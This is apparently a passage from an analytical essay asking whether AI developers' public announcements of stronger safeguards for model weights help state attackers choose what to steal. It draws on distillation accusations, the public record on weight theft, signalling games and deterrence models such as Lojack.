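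News of internal models also gets out in other ways. By August 2025, readers of AI Frontiers knew, without any safeguard announcement, that OpenAI had an unreleased model with "gold medal-level performance" on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. A month earlier, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency had accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mythos leaked too. An intelligence service may also have recruited someone inside an AI company, who could tell it more than it would learn from any press release.

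Governments can draw attention to a model too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's models. A Senate letter on model access, published in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026), objected that companies and allies could not plan if the government might restrict a model without notice on the basis of "non-public requirements". Someone who learned of the order would know which two models had worried officials, even if Anthropic had published nothing about its safeguards.

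How much an announcement helps an attacker also depends on how soon the attacker would have found out anyway. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4 gave no head start, because the model went on sale the same day. OpenAI's first statement about Astra gave at most 27 days, and perhaps less if rumours were already circulating. A month is a short time to plan a difficult theft from scratch, but an attacker that already had access to the company's network could use it. Mythos Preview is harder to judge because Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Without the leak and the announcement, most outsiders might have had to wait for a comparable model from another company, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months.

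### How Chinese companies chose which models to copy

Some evidence exists on how foreign organisations choose among American models, but it concerns distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers). In a joint warning in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

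The agencies named the models that the companies queried. Several were flagships at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but others were small and cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moonshot's list contains GPT-3, which was years out of date, and GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had moved on to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

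Safeguard levels do not seem to have guided the companies' choice of models. StepFun used three models that Anthropic had put under ASL-3 (Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and one that it had not (Haiku 4.5). DeepSeek's list also mixes the two, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies went after particular skills, such as reasoning, legal work, software engineering and customer service, and tried to take the best features of each model. The companies also ran quality checks to detect when an American provider was deliberately giving them worse answers. Detecting this requires measuring the models closely, and if the Chinese government knew about the campaigns, its intelligence services could presumably ask for the results. They would then have a detailed comparison of released American models without relying on threshold announcements.

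Anthropic's figures suggest how much testing is possible. The Straits Times reports that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent.

These are accusations by American companies and agencies, and China disputes them. In July 2026, before the agencies published their warning, Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China rejected claims of unfair distillation by its developers. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or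 made a mistake. Either way, the lists are better evidence of the general pattern than of which developer used which model, and when.

Distillation leaves the weights on the developer's machines, so none of this is evidence that anyone stole them. A distiller also needs a model it can already query, so the campaigns aren't evidence of how a state would choose among unreleased ones. A company can query a dozen models at once for fairly little money and drop a disappointing one the next day. A thief with one good attempt has to choose much more carefully and might give far more attention to a developer's warning.

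The campaigns are slight evidence that these companies don't already have the weights of the models they query. With a stolen copy, they could produce the same training data on their own computers, without fraudulent accounts or the risk that the provider would degrade the answers. The inference is weak, since an intelligence service might steal weights and not share them with commercial firms.

A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extracting a capability does not require stealing the model's weights.

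### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by a large group of experts, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. But AI Frontiers describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

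Warnings became more frequent in 2026. In a letter published by Senator Banks's office (2026), a group of senators told American AI companies at the end of April that weights were "an especially valuable target for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) and asked whether the companies could robustly secure them. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that, in the version addressed to Amazon, the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect access to weights or related assets. The letters express the senators' fears but are not evidence that weights were stolen.

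Five months later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. Reuters covered the letters (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine-translated French version). Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Alper wrote that only a few cases are known in which malicious actors allegedly stole weights. That wording is looser than the International AI Safety Report's and could include unconfirmed incidents. It does not establish that a state has stolen a leading model's weights.

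Likewise, no publicly known attempt to steal a model's weights has been linked to a threshold announcement. The closest cases are again distillation. For instance, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But distillation requires access to a model, so it would come after the model became available whether or not the developer announced stronger safeguards.

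The absence of a public case is probably only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model after an announcement, because RAND's interviews suggest that such a theft would rarely become public. If nine out of ten of these thefts stay secret, the probability of seeing no public case is 0.9 after one theft and 1 after none, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Someone who began by thinking such a theft 10% likely would still think it about 9% likely. Congress also keeps some of what it knows from the public; the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models, for example, has a classified annex.

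The data Khanna requested could do more to settle the matter if the companies gave dates as well as totals. One could then compare the number of serious attempts in the weeks before and after each announcement. Opus 4 would be a poor test because it launched on the same day as the announcement, and the launch alone may have attracted attackers. Astra would be a better one because OpenAI announced it well before releasing it. Even then, a rise in detected attempts might only mean that OpenAI's new monitoring was catching more of them.

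## Why protecting one target more heavily can reveal its value: signalling games

Using a likelihood ratio means treating the developer's habits as fixed, but developers can change them. A developer that expects announcements to attract thieves may stop making them, and an attacker who realises this will interpret its silence differently. Game theorists study this kind of mutual anticipation with signalling games, and several have applied them to defenders who must decide what to protect and how much to reveal about it. Their work is mostly about terrorism, so the targets are buildings and cities rather than model weights.

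### How a signalling game works

Suppose a museum is showing an original painting and a copy, and only the curator can tell them apart. A thief who can carry off just one has to guess. If the museum puts armoured glass in front of the original, that painting becomes harder to steal, but the thief now knows which one to take.

A signalling game has the same parts, in this order:

1. Chance settles the defender's type, which is whatever the defender knows and the attacker doesn't (here, which painting is the original). The attacker knows only the odds.
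2. The defender does something that the attacker can see.
3. The attacker revises its belief about the type, then picks a target or stays at home.

A museum that puts glass in front of both paintings is pooling. It acts the same way whichever painting is the original, so the thief learns nothing from the glass. A museum that protects only the original is separating. A museum could also bluff by protecting only the copy, but this works only while thieves don't expect it. If every museum bluffed, thieves would learn to take the painting without glass, and museums would have to stop bluffing. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would do better by changing only its own strategy and the attacker's beliefs match what each type of defender does.

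Outsiders can see the museum's armoured glass, but they can't normally see the controls around a model's weights. An AI developer can therefore protect one model heavily without signalling that it is valuable, as long as the developer doesn't announce the protection and nobody leaks it.

### Powell's dilemma

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a government that has to protect its sites before terrorists decide where to strike. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, describes Powell's model as having two assets, one of which has a vulnerability known only to the defender. The defender allocates its resources first, and the attacker, who may learn something from the allocation, then chooses where to strike.

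A defender who spends more on a highly vulnerable site reduces the expected loss from an attack there, but may also reveal that the site is vulnerable and so make an attack more likely. Powell found that the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need for protection when an extra dollar reduces the danger at more vulnerable sites by no more than it would elsewhere. In that case the defender pools, meaning it allocates its resources in the same way however vulnerable the site is. If an extra dollar does more good at the more vulnerable sites, the need to protect them may outweigh the need for secrecy.

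A simpler case than Powell's, with invented numbers, shows why the margin matters. A government has ten equally valuable bridges, one with a hidden crack. An attack would bring down the cracked bridge 80% of the time and any other bridge 50% of the time. The government can afford to reduce the risk by ten percentage points at one bridge, or by one point at each of the ten. If it visibly spends everything on the cracked bridge, the attacker targets that bridge and succeeds 70% of the time. If it spreads the money evenly, the attacker has to pick at random and succeeds 52% of the time. The government therefore does much better by keeping the crack hidden than by concentrating its spending on the cracked bridge.

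Now suppose the crack is cheap to repair, so the same money would cut the risk at that bridge by 60 percentage points. An attacker who saw the repair would go to one of the other bridges and succeed 50% of the time. Spreading the money would leave the attacker with a 51.5% chance, so the visible repair is now slightly better.

### From vulnerability to value

Powell's defender is hiding how easily a site would fall, while a threshold announcement mainly reveals how much the target is worth. The two affect an attacker in much the same way, because its expected gain from an attack is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the target. Powell's dilemma therefore also applies here. A developer that visibly protects a valuable model makes each attempt less likely to succeed but also makes an attempt more likely.

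His pooling result is harder to apply to AI models. Repairing a cracked bridge removes the weakness that made it attractive to attack, but a hardened model is just as useful to whoever steals it, so the protection can only work by making theft less likely to succeed. Revealing value is therefore worse than revealing a vulnerability that the defender is about to fix.

But protection also does more good on a valuable target. If a developer cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it saves 2.0 in expected loss on a model worth 10, but only 0.4 on a model worth 2. Measured by expected loss, the valuable model is easier to protect at the margin, which resembles the condition under which Powell's defender may stop pooling. So I don't think his theorem alone settles whether a developer should treat all its models alike.

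Some announcements also reveal vulnerability. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it was still building stronger protections for its models' weights, it revealed the kind of information Powell had in mind. That information stops being useful to an attacker once the protections are in place, but what OpenAI revealed about the value of GPT-6 Astra remains useful.

### Truth, secrecy and deception

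Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, gave the defender more ways to respond. In each period, the defender buys either short-term protection, such as police patrols, or capital protection, part of which lasts into the next period. It can disclose the purchase truthfully, keep it secret, or claim to have bought the other kind.

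The attacker starts with odds on which of two types it faces. If both types would send the same signal, it learns nothing and keeps those odds. If they would send different signals, it becomes certain of the type. It can also learn from an attack, because a success makes it more likely that the defender was weak. The chance that an attack succeeds is

$$\frac{a}{a+e}$$

where $a$ is the attacker's effort (1 for an attack, 0 for none) and $e$ is the effective defence. A defence of 1 lets half of all attacks through, a defence of 2 lets a third through, and a defence of 4 lets a fifth through, so each extra unit of defence achieves less than the one before.

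Zhuang and colleagues asked whether a defender would ever choose secrecy when telling the truth cost less. In most of their examples, an honest signal costs nothing, secrecy costs 1 and deception costs 2. They solved the game numerically for two periods, varying which fact was private.

The most relevant version here is the one in which the defender's private information is the value of the target. Nine defenders in ten have a target worth 10, and the tenth has one worth 20. An attack succeeds 40% of the time against either, so it is worth 4 or 8 to the attacker before costs. What happens depends on how much an attack costs:

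- At a cost of 2, the attacker attacks whatever it hears, so there is no point in hiding anything.
- At a cost of 4, the defender with the *less* valuable target keeps quiet, while the one with the valuable target tells the truth. The attacker strikes both in the first period but then leaves the quiet one alone, having learned that its target isn't worth much.
- At a cost of 6, both types behave in the same way and the attacker stays at home.

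At a cost of 4, silence marks the ordinary target, which is the opposite of what one might expect. This result looks fragile, because a defender with a valuable target could also keep quiet, at a cost of 1. If the attacker then mistook its target for an ordinary one, the defender would avoid a second attack that would cost it 8 on average. Still, owners of ordinary targets do gain by distinguishing them from valuable ones, and each owner that does so makes the remaining targets look more valuable. Anthropic distinguished two models in this way when it said that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. But because it owned both models, it also bore the consequences of any extra attention to Claude Opus 4.

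The case with an attack cost of 6 comes closest to the argument against threshold announcements. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the attacker's restraint to the high cost of attacking, but by their own formula an attack on a target known to be worth 20 would yield 8, which is more than the cost. The attacker holds back because it cannot tell the types apart, and an attack on a defender of unknown type yields only 4.4 on average. The owner of the valuable target would be attacked if it revealed the target's value, but it is safe because most other targets are ordinary and it behaves exactly as their owners do.

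In another version, only the defender knows how strong its defence is. A strong defender stays silent to distinguish itself from a weak one, and at some attack costs the weak defender imitates it. With a target worth 20 and an attack cost of 6, the weak defender stays silent a third of the time. Silence therefore gives the attacker partial information, lowering its belief that the defender is weak from 90% to 75%. At 75%, the expected gain from an attack equals its cost, so the attacker is indifferent, and it attacks silent defenders 85% of the time.

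When only the defender knew its own costs, it sometimes deceived the attacker outright. One type of defender found police patrols expensive, perhaps because its voters disliked them, so it bought capital protection and claimed to have bought patrols. At some attack costs, this deterred the attacker.

These results show that secrecy can benefit the defender, but not that it usually does. Zhuang and colleagues rarely found equilibria in which it did, and they cite earlier models without private information in which telling the truth was at least as good as secrecy. They note that real defenders keep secrets far more often than their model would suggest, and suspect that this is partly because game theory assumes fully rational players. Secrecy also lasted only one period when the attacker could see afterwards what the defender had bought, whereas deception could continue for longer if the attacker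 never found out.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model in which the attacker has the secret. The defender doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers, while the attacker sees exactly how the defender has allocated its resources. The defender prefers this allocation to be public.

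Bier (2005), in a report of the same title, explains why publishing an allocation can't leave the defender worse off. The defender could publish the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and the attacker would respond in the same way because it would have anticipated that allocation anyway. Publishing also gives the defender the chance to do better by steering the attacker. If the attacker can see that the most valuable targets are well defended, it may go for something less damaging.

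Steering attackers away from a target can also backfire, because the attacks it repels may land on something the defender values more. Bier shows that a target can be too secure in this sense. She imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only those with more than 100 storeys get it. If terrorists then moved on to 99-storey buildings, the owners of the tallest buildings would be safer, but society would gain almost nothing. When each target has its own owner, each owner has a reason to push attackers towards the others, and together they spend more on defence than a single owner of all the targets would. Similarly, an AI company that publicises strong security may protect its own weights partly by sending thieves to a competitor, which it would count as a success.

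The case for publishing depends on Bier's assumption that the attacker already knows how much the defender values each target, which is doubtful for AI models. She explicitly excludes an attacker who tries to infer those values from what the defender protects, but towards the end of the report she considers what would happen if the attacker didn't know them. The attacker could then learn them by watching which assets the defender protected. The defender might respond by keeping its investments secret "to avoid tipping off the attacker", or by protecting something worthless as a decoy. In one of her examples, which is close to weight theft, hackers looking for proprietary information often don't know which machine holds it, so defenders set up "honey pots", worthless machines that appear valuable.

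Secrecy can also help when a defender can't divide its protection. In Bier's example, one air marshal can't protect several flights at once, so if there are too few marshals to cover every flight, it helps to hide which flights have one. Hausken cites a related result by Bernhardt and Polborn that a country that values its targets about equally should distribute its defences at random and conceal them.

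Even in games where the defender can gain by publishing its defences, it has to guess well what the attacker wants. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, describe how a government that lets terrorists see its defences can lose by misjudging how much they value the targets. If the terrorists value the targets much more than the government thinks, it may overspend on the most valuable ones. If they value the targets much less than it thinks, it may suffer more damage because it left the low-value ones undefended. A developer could easily make this mistake, because the abilities its thresholds measure may not be the ones a state wants.

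The benefit of disguise also depends on whether the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. Guo, An and colleagues, in *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, illustrate this with a police station that has two districts to protect and, depending on the day, either one patrol unit or two. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, a station with two units raises its expected payoff from 2 to 2.8 by disguising one of them instead of publicly committing to a plan that uses both. A station with one unit gets −2 either way. Guo and colleagues then halve what the police lose from a successful attack in one district, without changing what the attacker gains there. Now public commitment is better, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3 for a station with two units and 0 instead of −1 for a station with one. The attacker goes to the district where a successful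 attack harms the police less, which is where the police want it to go.

An attacker can judge the value of a released flagship model fairly well for itself, so the situation is close to the one Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson describe. An unreleased model is more like the private-value case in Zhuang and colleagues. Neither case fits perfectly, because the developer doesn't know exactly what a particular state wants from a model, and the state doesn't know exactly what the model can do.

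### An illustration with two models

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter. A developer has two models, one worth 10 to a thief and the other worth 2, and loses whatever the thief gains. The thief gets one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.5 against an ordinary model and 0.3 against a hardened one. With the effort needed to harden one model, the developer could instead half-harden both and reduce the probability to 0.4 for each.

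The thief doesn't know which model is the valuable one, so it picks at random. With no hardening, the expected loss is half of 0.5 × 10 plus half of 0.5 × 2, which is 3.0. If the developer hardens the valuable model and announces it, the thief targets that model and the expected loss is 0.3 × 10, which is again 3.0, so the announcement cancels the whole benefit of the hardening. If the developer hardens the same model in secret, the thief still has to guess, and the expected loss falls to 2.0. This holds even if the thief knows that the developer always hardens its most valuable model, because the thief still can't tell which of the two it is.

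The table gives the expected loss for each policy, including when the thief is already 95% sure which model is valuable and when the hardening is stronger.

| What the developer does | Thief at 50/50 | Thief 95% sure | Thief at 50/50, hardening cuts success to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardens neither model | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Hardens the valuable model and announces it | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Half-hardens both models | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
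| Hardens the valuable model in secret | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The disclosure cost (the second row minus the fourth) is 1.0 when the thief is guessing, but only 0.1 when the thief is already 95% sure. (The general formula for the disclosure cost, applied to the valuable model alone, would give 1.5. But a thief who goes after the valuable model leaves the ordinary one alone, which saves 0.5.)

Two quantities decide the result. One is how likely the thief was to choose the valuable model anyway, and the other is how far the hardening reduces the chance of success. If $q$ is the probability that the thief would have picked the valuable model without the announcement, and $s$ is the chance of stealing it once it is hardened, the disclosure cost in this example is

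$$(1-q)(10s-1)$$

The first bracket is the share of attempts that the announcement redirects. The second is how much more a thief can expect per attempt from the hardened model than from the ordinary one, whose expected value is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The formula holds while $s$ is at least 0.1, because below that a fully informed thief would target the ordinary model. At $s = 0.1$ the two models are equally attractive, so knowing which is which doesn't help the thief, and the disclosure cost is zero.

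Pooling, which here means half-hardening both models, beats announced hardening when the thief is guessing which model is valuable and the hardening is modest. If hardening cuts the thief's chance of success to 0.3, announced hardening becomes better once the thief is more than about 69% sure which model is valuable. If the thief is still guessing, announced hardening becomes better once it cuts the chance of success below about 0.21. Pooling does a little better than the table suggests if the first improvements to security achieve the most, as in the $a/(a+e)$ formula. Half the extra effort would then reduce the chance of success to 0.375 instead of 0.4, and the expected loss from pooling would be 2.25.

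Announcing new safeguards is most worrying when the hardening is weak. Suppose the new controls work well against criminals but reduce a state's chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.45. If the state had been guessing which model was more valuable, the announcement would raise the expected loss from 3.0 to 4.5, and the developer would have done better to leave both models alone and say nothing. This could apply to ASL-3, which Anthropic did not design to stop states that specifically target the company. But the announcement does this harm only if the state was in real doubt. If it was already 95% sure, the same weak hardening would reduce the expected loss from 4.8 to 4.5, even with an announcement. A state interested in Claude Opus 4, which it could buy access to and test, was probably much closer to 95% sure than to guessing.

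### What the example leaves out

The illustration assumes that the thief's gain is exactly the developer's loss and that the thief always makes an attempt. Extra information can then only help the thief choose a target, so keeping quiet is never worse for the developer than announcing. Announcing could be better if attempts had a downside for the thief and news of strong defences deterred the thief from trying, or if, as in the second police example, the thief's preferred target were not the one whose loss would hurt the developer most.

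The example also allows only one attempt. A thief who could try each model once would expect to take 0.3 × 10 from the valuable model and 0.5 × 2 from the ordinary one, a total of 4.0, whether or not it knew which was which. Disclosure would therefore not increase the thief's expected take. The same objection applies to premise 1 when an attacker is already inside the company's network.

If there are several attackers, the harm from disclosure would depend on the attacker. A leading intelligence service with a source inside the company might learn nothing from an announcement, while a less well-informed one might change its target in response. A developer that considers only its most capable adversary could therefore underestimate the harm, though the less informed service is probably also less likely to succeed.

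Finally, the developer in the example knows what its models are worth, whereas a real one may add safeguards only as a precaution. Suppose the developer hardens the model it suspects is the valuable one, and is right 75% of the time. If it announces this, the thief goes for the hardened model, which is worth only 2 a quarter of the time, and the expected loss is 2.4. If the developer keeps quiet, the thief guesses and the expected loss is 2.2. The announcement therefore raises the expected loss by 0.2, compared with 1.0 when the developer knows which model is valuable. The increase is smaller because the developer is sometimes wrong, so the announcement sometimes directs the thief to the less valuable model.

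## Whether announced defences deter a state attacker

The thief in the two-model example always makes an attempt, but real attackers sometimes decide that a target isn't worth the trouble. The best reply to premise 3 is that a state might read about a developer's new defences, conclude that it would probably fail, and leave the model alone. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed, whereas deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of reprisals. If denial works well enough, the announcement makes a serious attempt less likely and the disclosure cost becomes negative.

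### Why well-protected targets may want attackers to know

*Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) models attackers who choose among computer systems. Those who want money put more effort into poorly protected systems, other things being equal, so an owner with strong protection can deter attacks by making that protection known. A visible control therefore stops some attacks and also leads attackers to spend their time elsewhere. In an earlier working paper, *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions*, Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2006) warned that owners who overlook the second effect will spend too little on security or spend in the wrong places.

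Owners of weak systems prefer to hide their weakness, but this may not work for long. If every well-protected company publishes its defences, attackers can guess why the others don't. Strong owners also don't benefit entirely at the expense of weak ones. In a conference version of the model, *Role of signaling in information warfare*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2007) found that signalling reduced the total loss from attacks.

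The result holds only if attackers can tell how well each target is protected and can switch easily between targets that are otherwise much alike. A ransomware gang fits this description, since it can extort money from a hospital as well as from an AI company, but a state that wants one particular unreleased model does not. Assuming that targets are otherwise alike is also a large assumption here, because a threshold announcement reveals that the model behind the defences is unusually valuable.

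### Hidden and advertised protection against car thieves

Economists have studied both kinds of protection in car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. The car carries no sticker, so a thief can't tell whether it has Lojack.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack's effect on car theft in the American markets where it became available, starting with Massachusetts in 1986. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. These are raw declines, and other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three Lojacks in a central city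 prevented one theft a year. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because thieves became more cautious about everyone's cars.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains the difference between hidden and visible protection with a simple rule. If $s$ is the chance that a theft succeeds, $B$ what the thief gains from success, $J$ what failure costs (mainly prison), and $C$ the cost of trying, the thief steals when

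$$sB - (1-s)J \ge C$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen car earns a thief 1,000 dollars, failure costs the equivalent of 20,000, and each attempt costs 200. Thefts succeed 97% of the time without Lojack and 50% of the time with it. If no car has Lojack, the thief's expected return before the cost of the attempt is 370 dollars, so stealing is profitable. If 2% of cars have a hidden one, the expected return on every car falls to about 173 dollars, which is less than the cost of an attempt, so the thief doesn't steal. If the thief can see which 2% have it, the thief can avoid those cars and still expect 370 dollars from each of the others.

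Gonzalez-Navarro studied a case in Mexico where thieves could tell which cars were protected. From 2002, Ford fitted Lojack to selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. The published study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, and that 18% of the thefts avoided moved to the same models in states without Lojack. The 2008 working paper had put the fall at 55% and found that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those avoided, so the estimate of displacement depends a lot on the analysis.

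The Mexican results support deterrence by denial. Advertised protection roughly halved theft of the cars that had it, and according to the published figures, most of the prevented thefts were not replaced by thefts of the same models elsewhere. But the thieves who did move went after unprotected cars of the same model. A state that wants a particular AI model could likewise look for a less protected copy of the weights, for instance at a cloud company that hosts them. Anthropic tried to prevent this under ASL-3 by requiring outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including penetration tests and protection against insiders.

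The honeypots mentioned in Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement resemble the hidden American Lojack. Honeypots are decoy systems that alert the defenders when someone touches them, and Anthropic disclosed that it used them but not where they were. An intruder who knows this has to treat every machine as a possible trap. That might slow down even a skilled intruder, who could lose both access and tools if discovered.

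### What it would take to put off a state

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is still worthwhile:

$$s^* = \frac{C+J}{B+J}$$

The amounts below are invented, but they show how differently a criminal gang and a state might respond to the same defences.

| Attacker (amounts in millions of dollars) | Gain $B$ | Cost of trying $C$ | Cost of failure $J$ | Lowest worthwhile chance |
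|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 5 | 1 | 20 | 84% |
| State that finds the model fairly useful | 100 | 20 | 50 | 47% |
| State that badly wants the model | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 7% |

The gang gives up unless it is nearly certain to succeed, so ordinary good security should deter it. The state that badly wants the model keeps trying until its chance of success drops below 7%. If it fails, its officers are unlikely to go to prison, and it mostly faces some diplomatic trouble and the loss of the zero-days it used.

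An announcement can change $B$ as well as $s$. Suppose a state values a model at 100 million dollars and thinks it has a 40% chance of stealing it. It would need a 47% chance to justify an attack, so it doesn't attack. The developer then announces better defences for a model with dangerous capabilities. The state lowers its estimated chance to 30% but raises its valuation to 300 million dollars, and at that value a 20% chance is enough. The state now attacks even though it knows the defences have improved.

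The result is different if the state already knew the model's value. If that value is 150 million dollars, the state needs at least a 35% chance of success to justify an attack. A state that put its chance at 50% would have attacked, but learning that the chance is 30% deters it. So announced defences are most likely to deter a state when the model is already on sale and the announcement reveals little new about its value.

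A state that gives up on stealing one developer's model could instead steal a similar one from a rival with weaker security. The announcement would then make the developer safer without making the public safer. The Chinese companies accused of distillation seem to treat American models as partly interchangeable. Their alleged targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The state doesn't have this option while only one developer's model has the ability it wants.

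The attacker may also wait for a new flaw or a careless employee. But a stolen model loses value as competitors catch up. If rivals need 6 to 12 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, as Anthropic predicted, persuading an attacker to wait a year does nearly as much good as stopping the theft.

The third alternative is to recruit an insider. Technical controls make this relatively more attractive, because an employee with legitimate access can get past many of them. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which makes a single recruit less useful. However, Anthropic placed insiders working for a state outside the scope of the ASL-3 standard, so anyone who read the announcement knew that the design did not cover them.

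### Claims that the attacker can't check

A state also has to decide whether to believe what a developer says about its defences. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, studied a defender whose claims carry no penalty and can't be verified. The defender has either a strong or a weak ability to retaliate and may claim to have either. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then relies on an alarm that sometimes misses attacks and sometimes sounds when there was none, and decides whether to retaliate.

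Complete honesty is never an equilibrium in this game. If attackers believed every claim, one type of defender would gain by pretending to be the other. Claims can still be partly informative, with strong defenders always claiming strength and weak ones claiming it some of the time. Welburn and colleagues compared this with equilibria in which the attacker ignores the claims, using two sets of numbers:

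| Example | Attack probability, claims ignored | Attack probability, claims partly informative | Defender's payoff, claims ignored | Defender's payoff, claims partly informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims deter | 77.2% | 71.5% | −0.36 | −0.298 |
| Claims attract attacks | 26.0% | 72.9% | −0.260 | −0.249 |

In the second example, the defender ends up slightly better off even though attacks nearly triple. It saves money because it retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks fall on strong defenders, who recover 90% of their loss by retaliating.

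In the first example, attacks fall on average because of admissions of weakness, not claims of strength, so the example doesn't support announcing strong defences. Its formulas imply that the attacker strikes about 87% of the time after a claim of strength and only 41% of the time after an admission of weakness. A defender who claims strength always retaliates, whether or not the alarm sounded, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. A defender who admits weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and then not every time, so an attacker who holds back usually escapes punishment.

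An AI company can't retaliate against a foreign government in the ordinary sense. Welburn and colleagues suggest that retaliation could also represent stopping an attack in progress, which a developer can do by cutting off a suspicious transfer. Even on that reading, the second example is a poor guide to weight theft, because a developer can't recover the file by reacting after it has left. The credibility problem does apply to weight theft. A developer with weak security would also like attackers to think its security was strong, so attackers have reason to discount a bare assertion.

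Evidence that is hard to fake should count for more. In 2025 Anthropic listed several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required outside audits. These are reasonable evidence that a company follows established practice, but they don't establish that it could keep out an intelligence service. An attacker who has already probed the company's systems may know more than the auditors about whether it could.

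### What Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed about states

Deterrence by denial works only if the attacker believes it would probably fail. Anthropic gave states no reason to believe this in May 2025, since it excluded programmes that specifically target the company from what ASL-3 security had to withstand. A state that read the announcement might even have become more confident. Criminals, by contrast, were within the standard's scope and have other targets, so the news that Anthropic had added over 100 controls could well send them elsewhere. Anthropic said it published to advance public discussion of how to develop AI safely. It didn't offer deterrence as a reason, and it denied having achieved "total assurance" against the threats it had considered.

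When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, neither company claimed that a determined state would fail to steal the weights.

Their hiring suggests that both companies take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI was reportedly hiring from the CIA. Constantin quoted the chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about state-backed espionage, as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Such hiring costs money and is harder to fake than a claim in a press release, so it might deter a little. It also confirms to foreign intelligence services that the companies have something they expect states to want.

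### Advance notice of an upgrade

Some announcements concern protection that doesn't exist yet. In February 2025, three months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. It said the model had improved somewhat on biological weapons tests and that future models might soon approach or cross the threshold. Afterwards, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protection even if it had not established that the model needed it.

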